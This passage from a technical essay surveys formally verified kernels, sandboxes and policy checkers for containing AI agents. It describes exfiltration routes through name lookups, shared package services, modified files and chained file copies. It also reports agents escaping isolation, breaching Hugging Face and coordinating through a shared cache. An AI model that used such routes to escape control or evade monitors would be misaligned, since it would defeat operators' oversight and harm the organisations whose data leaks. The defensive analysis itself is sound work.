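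The defenders then rewrote about 80,000 of the quadcopter's 100,000 lines of code, according to DARPA's *HACMS*. They wrote much of the new code in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors, and made the quadcopter reject every message without valid authentication. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in and failed. This version didn't yet use seL4, so the result isn't evidence about the kernel.

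In the next phase, both aircraft had a flight computer and a separate "mission computer" that ran seL4 and handled communication with the ground. On the quadcopter, one partition of the mission computer contained the critical code, and the other contained Linux and camera software, with access to the camera and Wi-Fi hardware. This time the Red Team also received full administrative rights inside the Linux partition. After six weeks, the attackers had neither escaped from that partition nor disrupted the flight of either aircraft. In one test they destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was in the air, and the quadcopter kept flying normally. DARPA later repeated the attack on the helicopter in flight with two test pilots on board, and the attackers again failed to escape their partition.

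Not all of the software on the aircraft was verified. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system that wasn't formally verified. They accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. The tool that built the complete system from its design was also mostly unverified.

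DARPA writes of the helicopter that "the system has yet to be successfully hacked". The Red Team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more cautious. It describes the security of the final vehicles as "unprecedented" against many important kinds of attack, but lists vulnerabilities that remained:

- One aircraft could leave the area to which its software was supposed to confine it, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software modelled its braking badly. In both cases the specification didn't match what people wanted.
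- The vehicles had weaknesses in their communications, much of which DARPA had excluded from the programme.
- Some users misunderstood what the verification tools guaranteed and built insecure systems with them.

In August 2021, DARPA took the quadcopter to the DEF CON hacking conference and invited everyone to attack it. Air Force Magazine reports that nobody succeeded. The attackers could do anything to the virtual machine that ran the camera software, but they couldn't get from there to the flight controls. For safety, the organisers had made the quadcopter unable to fly.

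A failed attack doesn't show that a system is secure, as the 1972 Air Force study pointed out about its tiger teams. The test with the Linux partition is still fairly strong evidence, because the attackers had the source code and started inside the system, with seL4 as the main barrier. Such tests can also reveal a bad configuration or a false assumption, which a proof about the kernel wouldn't cover. But HACMS excluded physical attacks and assumed correct hardware, and the published results are mostly about control and disruption, so they provide little evidence about whether a partition could have leaked secrets through timing. The attackers also didn't have today's AI tools for finding flaws.

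### LionsOS

For about its first ten years, seL4 was hard to build on. Heiser says that most successful products came from companies that worked closely with its developers or hired several graduates of the developers' university, UNSW Sydney. In response, his group developed LionsOS, an open-source operating system for devices such as vehicles and industrial controllers.

LionsOS consists of small, single-purpose modules, each running as a separate program that seL4 isolates. An ordinary operating system needs general policies for sharing memory, processor time and network bandwidth, because its developers can't know what people will run on it. The designer of a LionsOS system knows what it will run and can write a simple policy into one module. Another system can use a different module with the same interface. Before the system starts, the designer also fixes which modules exist and which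 may interact.

The effect is clearest in the driver for the Ethernet controller on the i.MX8 chip. The LionsOS version, written by a second-year student, has 569 lines, compared with 4,775 in Linux. The comparison is slightly unfair because LionsOS puts some of the work in a separate module, called a virtualiser, which shares the device between programs and keeps their data apart. But these modules are small too. In Heiser's design for a shop's payment terminal, most components have fewer than 500 lines.

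The payment terminal has new drivers for Ethernet and several simpler devices. It has no new graphics driver, so it runs the Linux one, unmodified, in a virtual machine. Heiser advises against using such drivers for safety-critical devices, since anything that depends on the driver also depends on the copy of Linux in the virtual machine.

### Proving a driver

Small drivers should be easier to verify, but a proof about the code alone isn't enough. Suppose a driver gives a network card a list of memory buffers. The card writes an incoming packet into a buffer and then sets a bit to return the buffer to the driver. If the driver reuses the buffer before the card sets the bit, the card may overwrite data in use. The driver can make this mistake even if its own code has no memory errors. To rule it out, the proof needs a formal model of the card that specifies when the card may write to each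 buffer.

At the 2026 seL4 Summit, several groups presented work on such proofs. Miki Tanaka's group at UNSW Sydney is developing Pancake, a low-level language designed to make verification easier, and is using it to rewrite LionsOS components from C. The group's engineers can verify Pancake programs in a proof assistant or translate them for Viper, a verification tool that uses SMT solvers. The group hopes Viper will reduce the effort the proofs take. Liam Murphy's device models, derived from the hardware's source code, are meant for Pancake drivers, so that the proof would cover both the driver and the device.

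Most existing devices have C drivers and secret hardware designs. Michal Podhradsky of the company Galois reports on a project with DornerWorks to verify a C driver for an Ethernet device in a deployed system. The team had little time and money, so they kept the existing driver and used CN, a tool from Cambridge for proving properties of C functions. They verified the driver together with a model of the device reconstructed from an Intel datasheet, and they replaced the calls to seL4 with stand-ins that had minimal specifications. The result therefore depends on the datasheet being right and on seL4 behaving like the stand-ins.

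### What a program's proof needs from the kernel

The proof of a driver or firewall on seL4 assumes that each system call satisfies a contract with a precondition P and a postcondition Q. A group at UNSW Sydney used such contracts to verify the main loop of the Microkit, a library for building systems on seL4. Sison points out that nobody has yet proved that seL4 satisfies these contracts. Developers rely on the English reference manual, and no proof shows that seL4's abstract specification does what the manual describes.

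The difficulty is that the specification describes what happens each time the processor enters the kernel, whereas a single system call can involve many such entries. Suppose a program calls Recv to wait for a signal:

1. The kernel finds no signal and suspends the program.
2. Other programs run. They make any number of unrelated system calls, and interrupts arrive.
3. Another program calls Signal. The kernel wakes the first program, and its Recv call returns.

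To prove the contract, one can look for a condition W that describes the waiting program, for example that it is waiting for this signal and its private memory is unchanged. Step 1 must lead from P to W, every event in step 2 must preserve W, and step 3 must lead from W to Q. Even for the case where a signal is already there and the program doesn't have to wait, Sison's group had to prove new, more specific lemmas about the kernel, including that it leaves the rest of the caller's state unchanged.

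Sison knows of no earlier kernel project that proved such contracts for calls that wait for another program. His group has almost finished the proofs for a few cases and will continue with the calls that the Microkit uses. The gap doesn't seem fundamental, since the xv6 proof covers the kernel and some user programs in one theorem. Until someone closes it for seL4, though, even a verified firewall running on the kernel will depend on an interpretation of the manual that nobody has proved correct.

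### Starting with the right capabilities

The firewall argument also requires the configuration to be right when the system starts. The first user program creates the other components and distributes the capabilities. If this program accidentally gave A a capability for buffer 2, the configuration would be wrong even though every theorem about the kernel still held.

Andronick and Klein describe capDL, a language for stating which capabilities each component should hold. It has a precise mathematical meaning, so the same description can be used to prove both that the system starts in the described state and that this state satisfies the security policy. When they wrote, linking all of this automatically was still a goal. The HACMS team generated the aircraft's configuration from a formal model of the design, which avoids copying errors, but the team didn't verify most of the tool that generated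 it.

### Correct components that fail together

In the summit programme, Anjana Rajan of the company Atalanta warns that "local correctness does not translate to system reliability". For example, the firewall might accept a new message from A only after B has acknowledged the previous one, while B acknowledges a message only after receiving the next. Each component could meet its own specification, yet after one message both would wait forever, and B would receive no further messages, whether forbidden or useful.

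Developers can find such problems by giving each component a contract with an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. If component i has the assumption Aᵢ and the guarantee Gᵢ, and the whole system has the assumption A and the guarantee G, the main thing to prove is:

**A and all the Gᵢ together imply G and every Aᵢ.**

Components often depend on each other, so the tools build the proof one time step at a time to avoid circular reasoning. Cofer and colleagues used one such tool, AGREE, to verify the helicopter's rules about which ground stations may give it which commands. AGREE doesn't check the internals of the smallest components, so developers have to show by other means, such as testing, that these meet their contracts.

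Contracts help only with what people include in them. If a contract contains a wrong figure for how quickly a vehicle can brake, the proof will still succeed, but the vehicle may crash. INSPECTA, the project led by Collins Aerospace, therefore also generates monitors that check contracts while the system runs. The monitors can detect that an assumption has failed, though perhaps too late to prevent damage.

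### Systems that change while they run

All of this is easier if the components and their capabilities stay fixed, because the developers can then check the configuration once, before the system starts. If the system creates and removes components while it runs, they have to prove that every configuration it can reach is safe, and the program that distributes capabilities stays in the trusted base. The device with the router has only two basic configurations, and even there the hardest part of the invariant concerned the changes between them.

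Servers change much more often. Guangtao Zhu of UNSW Sydney has built Carrels, a prototype on LionsOS that can start, stop and move small services while the system runs. Zhu reports low overhead in preliminary tests but does not report a proof of the code that manages the services.

A designer can avoid some of this work by fixing the compartments and changing only the programs inside them. The firewall argument doesn't depend on what A does, so an operator could replace A every day as long as the new program received the same capabilities. If A's secrets mattered, something would also have to wipe the compartment between programs, as the manager does for the router. Fixed compartments should suit a machine with a known number of similar jobs. An operator who needs new compartments and connections on demand has to either trust the program that creates them or verify it.

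## What must be trusted on a machine that runs AI agents

In the firewall example, component A could be an AI agent. But a machine that runs agents also has network cards, stored credentials, management software and often a graphics processor, and some of these can undo the kernel's isolation. Which of them an operator has to trust depends on the property. One that most operators would want is:

**Data leave the agent's environment only through the approved network service, and only to approved destinations.**

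The environment is everything the agent can use directly, including its files, its memory and the programs it starts. The property requires that the service is the only way out of the environment and that the service checks destinations correctly. The property doesn't cover timing channels or what a destination does with the data.

### The path of a single request

Suppose the agent starts a program that downloads a software package. In a typical setup, the request takes this path:

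1. The kernel in the agent's environment turns the request into network packets.
2. If the environment is a virtual machine, its monitor simulates a network card and passes the packets on.
3. A proxy, which makes connections on behalf of other programs, checks that the destination is on a list.
4. If the destination requires a password or key, the proxy gets it from a credential store.
5. A driver gives the packets to the physical network card.

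Management software created the environment beforehand, connected it to the proxy and wrote the list. This software and the proxy are always in the trusted base for the property, because either could send data to the wrong place.

Whether the credential store is part of the trusted computing base depends on what it holds. It is if it holds the administrator's key to the proxy, because an agent with that key could approve any destination. A store that holds only website passwords is not, because a stolen password doesn't open a new way out. *59 posts tagged “sandboxing”* (Willison, 2026) describes tools that give the agent only a placeholder, which the proxy replaces with the real credential when it forwards a request to an approved destination. This prevents the agent from revealing the credential but makes the proxy more complicated.

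Name lookups are an easily overlooked way for an agent to send data off the machine. To find a website's numerical address, a program sends the site's name to a name server, which may forward it to a server that an attacker runs. An agent can hide data in that name. Green (2026), in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, mentions that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September after an agent used the lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends allowing lookups only through designated trusted servers.

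A list of approved addresses can also be too coarse. Wang and Zheng (2026) point out that an agent with legitimate access to an address may be able to reach an attacker's service at the same address. *Sandlock*, their paper, therefore lets operators write rules about the individual pages or functions that the agent requests. Most web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy can apply such rules only if the agent's environment accepts a certificate that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. Even an approved company's own service can be a problem. Agents that use Claude need to contact Anthropic, and Willison mentions a way to steal data through Anthropic's file interface.

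Data can also leave through files. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of a coding agent that changes a software package on the user's computer. If the user's editor later runs that package, the agent's code runs outside the sandbox that restricts the agent, where it may have full network access. The property therefore fails if other programs run files that the agent can change, even if the proxy works perfectly.

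### Three hosts

In a **Linux container**, the agent's programs share a kernel with the proxy, the credential store and the network driver, so a single kernel flaw can let the agent bypass all of them. Lighter sandboxes have the same weakness. Sandlock, which Wang and Zheng developed for AI agents, restricts programs using Linux's mechanisms and has about 7,000 lines of Rust. It adds only about 5 milliseconds when a program starts, but its developers assume the Linux kernel is trustworthy and don't consider attacks that exploit kernel flaws.

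**The agent can run in a virtual machine on a hypervisor with a verified core.** SeKVM is the best example here because its developers have published its size, whereas AWS has not published the size of the Nitro Isolation Engine. The agent gets its own copy of Linux, and a flaw in that copy no longer breaks the property, which concerns what a virtual machine can send out. But SeKVM's theorems are mainly about protecting virtual machines from the host. If the agent exploits a flaw in the simulated network card and takes over the host's Linux, it still can't read other virtual machines' private data, but it can send its own data anywhere because the host's Linux operates the real network card.

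The host's Linux therefore stays in the trusted base for this property, even though SeKVM's proof removes it from the base for the confidentiality of other virtual machines. It is harder for the agent to reach than from a container, because the agent has to go through a few simulated devices and can't call the host's kernel directly. An operator can also move networking off the host, as AWS does with separate cards, but the cards' software then becomes part of the trusted base.

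**A virtual machine on seL4 with a separate network component.** Neither the agent's virtual machine nor its monitor has a capability for the network card. They can only put messages in a buffer that the network component reads. An agent that takes over the monitor still can't send data anywhere else, so the monitor is outside the trusted base for this purpose. This helps because monitors are complicated and generally unproved. At the 2026 seL4 Summit, for example, Robbie VanVossen of DornerWorks presented a monitor that his company is writing in Rust for satellite software. Using Rust prevents many memory errors but doesn't prove that the monitor is correct.

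The table shows what each host requires people to trust for this property:

| Part | Linux container | Virtual machine on SeKVM | Virtual machine on seL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel or hypervisor | Linux, more than 2 million lines, unproved | Core of 3,800 lines, proved; host Linux, more than 2 million lines, unproved | 8,500 lines, proved; about 1,500 lines of assembly and start-up code, unproved |
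| Virtual machine monitor | None | Trusted, unproved | Not trusted |
| Network driver | Part of Linux | Part of host Linux | Trusted, 569 lines for one Ethernet controller, unproved |
| Network proxy | Trusted, probably thousands of lines, unproved | Same | Same, or a simple filter of a few hundred lines that people could prove |
| Credential store | Trusted if it holds keys to the proxy or the management software | Same | Same, but in its own component |
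| Management software | Trusted, often large, unproved | Same | A fixed configuration and a start-up program; proof incomplete |

The figure of 2 million lines comes from SeKVM's developers. Linux has about 40 million in total, but no machine uses all of them.

Heiser's rule of thumb is one to three bugs per thousand lines of code. At that rate, two million lines of Linux would contain 2,000 to 6,000 bugs. The seL4 host's driver, the unproved parts of its kernel and a proxy the size of Sandlock would total about 9,000 lines and contain 9 to 27 bugs. Only some of these bugs would let data out. The seL4 estimate omits the libraries that a full proxy needs for network protocols and encryption, which could be larger than everything else on that host.

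A designer can avoid those libraries by having the network component check only the address on each packet. The agent's own copy of Linux would then handle the protocols and encryption, and flaws in it wouldn't break the property. But a component this simple can't detect which page the agent requests from an approved address. The designer therefore has to choose between coarse rules, enforced by a program that people could realistically prove correct, and detailed rules, enforced by a program too big for most projects to prove.

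The seL4 proofs are also limited to a single core, and none covers seL4 as a hypervisor on Intel or AMD processors. The comparison therefore shows what a purpose-built machine could achieve. Today, an operator with ordinary cloud servers can't get what the third column describes, but can still restrict the agent's network access. NVIDIA's guidance treats network restrictions as mandatory but only recommends a separate kernel for the sandbox. That seems right, because an agent that can upload the data doesn't need to escape the sandbox to leak it.

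### Graphics processors

Most large AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), but the tools an agent uses often don't need one. In a setup Willison describes, the agent runs outside the sandbox and sends only commands into it, so the GPU can be in a different machine from the sandbox. However, an agent that trains models or runs simulations may need a GPU in its own environment.

GPUs are much more complicated to control than network cards. AMD's GPU driver makes up several million lines of the Linux source code, most of them generated descriptions of the hardware. Verifying even half a million lines would take about 650 person-years at seL4's rate of effort, if the driver could be split into independent modules of seL4's size. The GPU also has its own processors, which run firmware, software that the manufacturer supplies, usually without source code. This firmware helps control which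 programs may use which parts of the GPU's memory.

Like other devices with direct memory access, a GPU needs an IOMMU to restrict which memory it can reach. The IOMMU keeps a separate table of permitted pages for each device. Suppose the agent's virtual machine occupies pages 1,000 to 1,999 of the host's memory, and the GPU's table contains only those pages. If faulty GPU firmware tries to write to page 5,000, the IOMMU blocks the write. The driver and firmware can then do anything inside the agent's environment without damaging the rest of the machine.

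For a proof to cover this, someone has to show that:

- the GPU's table never contains a page that belongs to anyone else;
- before the kernel reuses a page, it removes the page from the table and clears any copy of the entry that the IOMMU has cached;
- the IOMMU applies the right table to each device and can't be bypassed.

The first two are facts about software, and the third is an assumption about hardware. Neither seL4 nor the Nitro Isolation Engine has a complete proof of the software part yet.

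The IOMMU doesn't help when two customers share a GPU, because it checks access to the host's memory and not to the GPU's own. The separation between the customers then depends on the GPU's hardware, driver and firmware. In 2024, the security firm Trail of Bits showed that on some GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, one program could read data that another had left in the GPU's local memory, including parts of a language model's answers. Some data-centre GPUs can be divided into partitions with separate memory, but customers have to trust the manufacturer's implementation. Giving each customer a whole GPU is safer, though expensive, and something still has to wipe the GPU's memory before the next customer uses it.

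Manufacturers have verified some of their firmware. NVIDIA, for example, has written security-critical parts in SPARK, a programming language with tools that can prove the absence of errors such as buffer overflows. Proving the absence of such errors is useful, but it is a much weaker result than seL4's confidentiality theorem. No manufacturer appears to have published a proof that its GPU keeps two customers' data apart.

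GPUs are probably the hardest part of an AI machine to formally verify, because outsiders usually lack the firmware source code and the exact hardware description that a proof needs. Both the firmware and the hardware also change with each generation of GPUs. A manufacturer could do the verification, but it would have to verify a large concurrent system and then repeat much of the work a few years later.

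For the property about outgoing data, an operator can keep the GPU outside the trusted base by assigning it to a single agent and restricting it to that agent's memory. Its driver and firmware can then be treated like the agent itself, because whatever they do, their data can leave only through the network component. This requires a working IOMMU. It fails in large clusters where network cards read GPU memory directly to save time, because that data bypasses the network component.

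### Verified WebAssembly sandboxes

Some agents need to run only short programs, such as a script that reformats a table. WebAssembly, an instruction format that originated in web browsers, offers a smaller boundary around such programs. Each WebAssembly program has its own block of memory and can use files or the network only through functions provided by a host program, called the runtime.

Before a WebAssembly program runs, a compiler usually translates it into ordinary machine code and adds checks that keep it within its own memory. To make the code faster, the compiler may then move or remove some of these checks. Johnson, in *Research Statement*, explains that mistakes at this stage have caused severe security flaws in widely used compilers. He and his colleagues developed VeriWasm, which checks the finished machine code, so that nobody has to trust the compiler. In simplified form,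 it establishes two facts:

1. Every instruction that accesses memory stays within the areas the program may use.
2. Every jump leads to an instruction that VeriWasm has also checked, or to a function that the runtime provides.

If the program starts at a checked instruction, its first step stays within bounds and leads to another checked instruction or to the runtime. The same is true of each later step, so the program never accesses memory outside its areas. VeriWasm can check each instruction with only a little information about the surrounding code, so it is fully automatic and finishes in seconds. Like the check of seL4's binary, it removes the compiler from the trusted base. But it proves much less, only that the program stays in its sandbox and not that the compiler translated it correctly.

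The runtime can also have flaws. Suppose a program has 5,000 bytes of memory that start at address 10,000. It asks the runtime to read 200 bytes from a file and put them at address 14,900. The last of these bytes would be at 15,099, beyond the end of the program's memory at 14,999, so the runtime must refuse. In general, for a block of m bytes starting at address b, and a request to put n bytes at address a, the runtime has to check:

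**b ≤ a and a + n ≤ b + m**

Johnson and his colleagues used automatic tools to verify a runtime called WaVe. Their proof covers checks like this one and the rules about which files and network connections each program may use, so it covers part of what the proxy does on the other hosts. To keep the proof manageable, they modelled only the effects of system calls that a user program can see. In their model, for example, a read request may change up to n bytes at the given address, but the model leaves out how the kernel finds the file.

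The kernel is still in the trusted base, because WaVe's proof assumes that system calls behave as its model describes. If the kernel wrote 300 bytes after a request for 200, the extra 100 bytes could overwrite data that doesn't belong to the program. But a WebAssembly program can't make system calls directly, so it has far fewer ways to exploit a kernel flaw than a program in a container.

According to Johnson, the cloud company Fastly used VeriWasm to check that customers' programs couldn't access each other's memory. His work with Fastly on WaVe also exposed dangerous ambiguities in WASI, the standard interface between WebAssembly programs and runtimes. WebAssembly also suits platforms that run many small jobs. Colorguard, another of Johnson's projects, lets a platform fit 16 times as many sandboxes into the same range of memory addresses, whereas seL4's confidentiality theorem covers at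 most 256 domains.

But the theorems about WebAssembly are weaker. Neither VeriWasm nor WaVe rules out attacks such as Spectre between sandboxes that share a processor core. Many agents also need a command line, compilers and a browser, which don't easily run as WebAssembly. Willison has had some success running code written by an agent in a small version of Python. For agents that need more, a virtual machine is usually more practical, although they can still run individual scripts in WebAssembly inside it.

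### What a verified kernel would have changed in July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the agents reached the internet mainly through flaws in a package service they had permission to use. A verified kernel would not have prevented that access. It would have ruled out the kind of Linux kernel flaw that agents used on 19 July to take control of a machine in OpenAI's own cluster, but OpenAI reports that the activity inside its systems did not contribute to the attack on Hugging Face.

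The package service was part of the trusted base for outgoing data, because it had its own internet access, and for keeping agents apart. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the service. As they understand it, the service's developers hadn't designed it to stop users from communicating. If the network policy lets both A and B exchange data with a service, no theorem about the kernel can guarantee that the service won't pass data between them.

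Other failures were operational. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that in late May an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in July didn't know about the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also emphasises warnings that the company missed or didn't act on.

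In response to the breach, OpenAI now requires high-risk code written by models to run in virtual machines, and it removed the package service from the affected environment. It is also adding two separate layers of network restrictions and preventing programs from changing their own network boundaries. The network and service changes address the cause of the breach more directly than a new kernel would have.

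### Whether sandboxing is enough

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, uses the incident to discuss whether sandboxes can contain agents at all. In a passage that Willison quotes, Green points out that agents in separate sandboxes left each other instructions in a shared package cache, which changed what the recipients did. He argues that personal agents could pass instructions the same way through email, Slack or shared documents, and that this could allow a worm, a program that spreads from one machine to the next. This could happen even if every sandbox worked as intended, because a personal agent is supposed to read email.

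This is a strong argument against relying on sandboxing alone, and it still applies when the kernel is formally verified. The kernel can control which agents may send messages to which others, but it can't detect whether a message will persuade its recipient to do something harmful.

Some other criticisms of sandboxes are reasons to verify more. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses a warning that an off-the-shelf virtual machine gives a capable agent too much code to attack. A small verified base would remove most of that code. In the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), the computer scientist James Mickens calls for stronger sandboxes and says his group has worked on software and hardware to make escapes harder. He doesn't specifically discuss formal proofs, but they would also make escapes harder.

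A verified kernel removes one class of failure, in which an agent exploits a kernel bug to escape. That matters partly because other protections depend on the kernel. OpenAI's report recommends several independent controls, so that an agent would have to defeat all of them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack has a 1% chance of getting past a sandbox and a 1% chance of getting past a network filter. If these chances are independent, its chance of getting past both is 0.01%. But if both controls run on the same kernel, and the attack has a 0.5% chance of taking over that kernel, its chance of getting past both is at least 0.5%, fifty times higher. A reliable kernel can therefore be valuable even when most attacks target something else.

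A verified kernel helps most when the agent has few permitted connections. On a machine that only analyses local files, a kernel bug may be the agent's main way out, and a proof would remove most of the risk. An agent with access to email, a package service and the web has easier ways out. Its operator would probably gain more from first restricting those services and treating any that several agents share as part of the trusted base.

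## Verified rules for what an agent may do

A kernel can control where an agent's messages go, but not what they contain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives the example of a sandbox that permits email, which an agent can use to send out sensitive data.

A policy checker therefore has to examine each request that would cross the boundary. It can be small because it only judges requests, while the agent has to come up with them. Cedar, a language that AWS developed for authorisation rules, is a good example. Each Cedar rule permits or forbids some kind of request. For a request q, the decision is:

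**allow(q) = (at least one permit rule matches q) and (no forbid rule matches q)**

AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* explains that the rules contain no loops and can't use files or the network, so evaluating one is quick and changes nothing. Cedar's developers report that an earlier formal model of the Cedar language had about 6,000 lines, and that the longest proof about rule evaluation and decisions had about 200 lines. seL4's first proof had 200,000 lines.

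### Three claims about a checker

Someone who calls an agent's rules "verified" could mean any of these:

- **The checker applies its rules correctly.** If a rule forbids an upload, the checker refuses it.
- **The rules have a stated property.** For example, they permit no request to a host outside the company.
- **The rules exclude the harm the operator cares about.** For example, customer data never reaches a competitor.

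A checker can correctly enforce a bad rule. Even if the rules provably confine an agent to the company's own hosts, one of those hosts might run a mailing list with outside subscribers, so the agent's messages could still leave the company. The fifth premise requires that the proven property cover the harm it is meant to prevent, and as with any specification, no proof can show that it does.

### Cedar's model and its production code

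Cedar's proofs are about a model, and a separate program makes the actual decisions. According to Cedar's documentation, the developers wrote an executable model in Lean and proved properties of it, such as that a forbid rule always overrides a permit rule. They also proved that if the validator, which checks rules before anyone uses them, accepts a rule, evaluating that rule on valid input never causes a type error.

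The production code is in Rust, and according to Lean's website it is about ten times as long as the model. The developers connect the two by differential testing. A program generates random rules and requests, runs both versions on them, and reports any difference in the results. Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*, puts the number of these tests at about 100 million every night. Shah (2024), in *A Lean Formalization of Cedar*, counted 25 bugs that such tests had found and 4 that came to light when a proof failed. (The model was then in Dafny, another verification language.)

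This link is weaker than seL4's refinement proof because it covers only the inputs tried. Suppose the model and the code disagree on a fraction p of random inputs. The chance that N tests all miss the disagreement is:

**(1 − p)^N ≈ e^(−pN)**

With 100 million tests a night, a disagreement on one input in ten million has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going undetected that night. A disagreement on one input in ten billion has a 99% chance of going undetected for one night, but less than a 3% chance of going undetected for a year. These figures are more reassuring about accidents than about an agent trying to get past the checker, because Cedar is open source and the agent can study the code instead of trying inputs at random.

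### Does a change widen what the agent can reach?

A correct checker doesn't help if a rule permits too much. This is a particular risk with agents, which may ask for more access mid-task. OpenShell, which NVIDIA offers as a secure runtime for agents, controls their access to files, networks and credentials. Under a design proposal for OpenShell, an agent could suggest and explain a change to its own policy. A "policy prover" would independently work out what authority the change would grant, so a reviewer wouldn't have to trust the agent's explanation.

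The prover translates policies into logic for Z3, an SMT solver. In simplified form, let (b, h, p, m) stand for a request in which program b contacts host h on port p with method m, such as GET for reading or POST for sending data. Suppose the current policy lets the download program curl read from GitHub's programming interface:

**Old(b, h, p, m): b = curl and h = api.github.com and p = 443 and m = GET**

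The agent asks for permission to use the version-control program git as well:

**New(b, h, p, m): Old(b, h, p, m), or (b = git and h = github.com and p = 443)**

The query is then:

**Are there b, h, p and m such that New(b, h, p, m) is true and Old(b, h, p, m) is false?**

The solver returns yes, with the example b = git, h = github.com and p = 443. If no such values existed, the solver would have proved that the change adds nothing, at least among the requests the model can represent. The same query can compare a proposed policy with a maximum an organisation has set. OpenShell's developers have also drafted a way to score how much a change adds, so that a narrow grant can go through while a broad one triggers a review.

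Running the query in both directions shows whether two policies are equivalent. Google's *Securing the agentic era* (2026) describes such a check for another rule language, CEL. Its example rule allows ports 80 and 443 in production. Suppose someone shortens it to "in production and port 80, or port 443". The new rule also allows port 443 outside production, and a solver would find that case at once. Cedar supports this kind of analysis too. CNCF, a foundation for open-source cloud software, writes that Cedar's designers kept the language simple enough for precise automated analysis.

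The git request also shows that a solver's findings depend on its model of the system. An earlier proposal by OpenShell's developers describes a policy meant to give read-only access to GitHub, which blocks every method that writes through the API. If the policy also lets git connect, the rules about methods don't apply to it, because git uses its own protocol inside an encrypted connection. An agent with an access token that permits writing can then change the code on GitHub, even though every layer works as designed. A solver can detect this only if someone has specified in its model that git can write over such a connection and what the token permits.

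### A leak that breaks no rule

Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, give an example in which each action is acceptable by itself. An agent may read a company's confidential server inventory for local checks. It may also upload a status report to GitHub. It then does the following:

1. It uploads the report, which contains nothing confidential.
2. It copies the inventory over the report.
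3. It uploads the report again, with exactly the same command as before.

A Cedar rule that allows uploading this file to this host allows both uploads. An OpenShell policy that grants the same access allows all three steps, because nothing in the policy relates the contents of the second upload to the inventory. The inventory leaked even though the checker applied its rules correctly and the rules confined uploads to one approved host. An email to an approved address could leak it the same way.

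To prevent this, the checker must keep some record of earlier calls. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) explains that a call can be safe alone but harmful after an earlier one. AWS therefore extended Cedar with a language called Dogwood, which InfoQ (2026) describes as a way to specify what a sequence of calls may do in combination. A Dogwood rule can block the upload of a file if the agent copied the inventory into it within the last 24 hours.

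But Dogwood remembers events and not where each file's contents came from. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, the rule no longer matches. Sistla and colleagues calculate that with m kinds of copying action, rules that cover chains of up to k copies need this many patterns:

**m + m² + … + mᵏ**

With three kinds of action, covering chains of up to four copies requires 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies matches none of them. A rule could instead forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory. This would catch every chain but also block harmless reports.

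### Tracking where data came from

Tether, developed mainly at Google, attaches a label to each file and network address. In the example policy, the confidentiality labels are Public, Internal, Sensitive and Secret, in increasing order of strictness. Separate labels record whether data is trusted. Tether also keeps a label T for everything the agent has seen. Write L(x) for the label of file x, and a ⊔ b for the stricter of two labels. Three of Tether's eleven kinds of action then work roughly like this:

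- If the agent **reads** x, T becomes T ⊔ L(x).
- If the agent **writes** to x, L(x) becomes L(x) ⊔ T, because the agent may be writing down something it has seen.
- If a command **copies** x to y without showing the contents to the agent, L(y) becomes L(x), and T stays the same.

A rule names a kind of action and a condition on the labels. The example needs only one rule, which allows an upload of x only if T ⊔ L(x) is Public. At first the report is Public, so Tether allows the upload. Copying the inventory makes the report Sensitive, so Tether refuses the second upload. The data keeps its label through any number of copies, while a report made from a public template stays Public and can still be uploaded.

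The developers wrote the rule language in Lean and proved four properties of the engine for any set of labels:

- Adding permissive rules to a policy can't override a rule that denies an action.
- If one policy requires another, nothing in the first can bypass a refusal by the second.
- The order of the rules doesn't matter.
- A refused action leaves the labels and the agent's privileges unchanged.

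Unlike Cedar, Tether runs its Lean definition directly, so there is no separate production version to compare with the definition. The developers suggest that a faster version could be written in Rust and tested the way Cedar is.

They also proved seven properties of the 24 rules they used in their experiments. One is that if the agent starts without Secret data, it never sees any. Part of the proof shows that T can't become Secret, however many actions the agent takes. Only reading a file and receiving data from the network can change T, and the rules allow either only if the data is at most Sensitive. The stricter of two labels that are both at most Sensitive is also at most Sensitive. The rest of the proof shows that Secret data can't lose its label on the way to the agent. Another property is that Sensitive data reaches only the local machine and the services of the application the agent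 works on.

### What tracking costs

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether on recorded runs of coding agents from two benchmarks, MonitoringBenchHonest and LinuxArena. In some runs the agent also pursued a harmful side task. The researchers compared Tether with Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model judges each command:

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked (of 344) | Harmless runs blocked (of 1,590) |
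|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 (100%) | 74 (4.7%) |
| Auto Mode, default settings | 315 (91.6%) | 155 (9.7%) |
| Auto Mode, given Tether's rules | 307 (89.2%) | 55 (3.5%) |

The 100% figure in the table covers only runs in which Tether can model every action, which excludes runs that use background processes or databases. Tether can block those outright but can't yet track data through them. The researchers also refined the rules on runs from the benchmarks, so new attacks might do better. They judge that no formal monitor could catch the harm in 28.2% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena, because recognizing it requires understanding the content. For example, an agent can put malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit without violating any rule about data flow.

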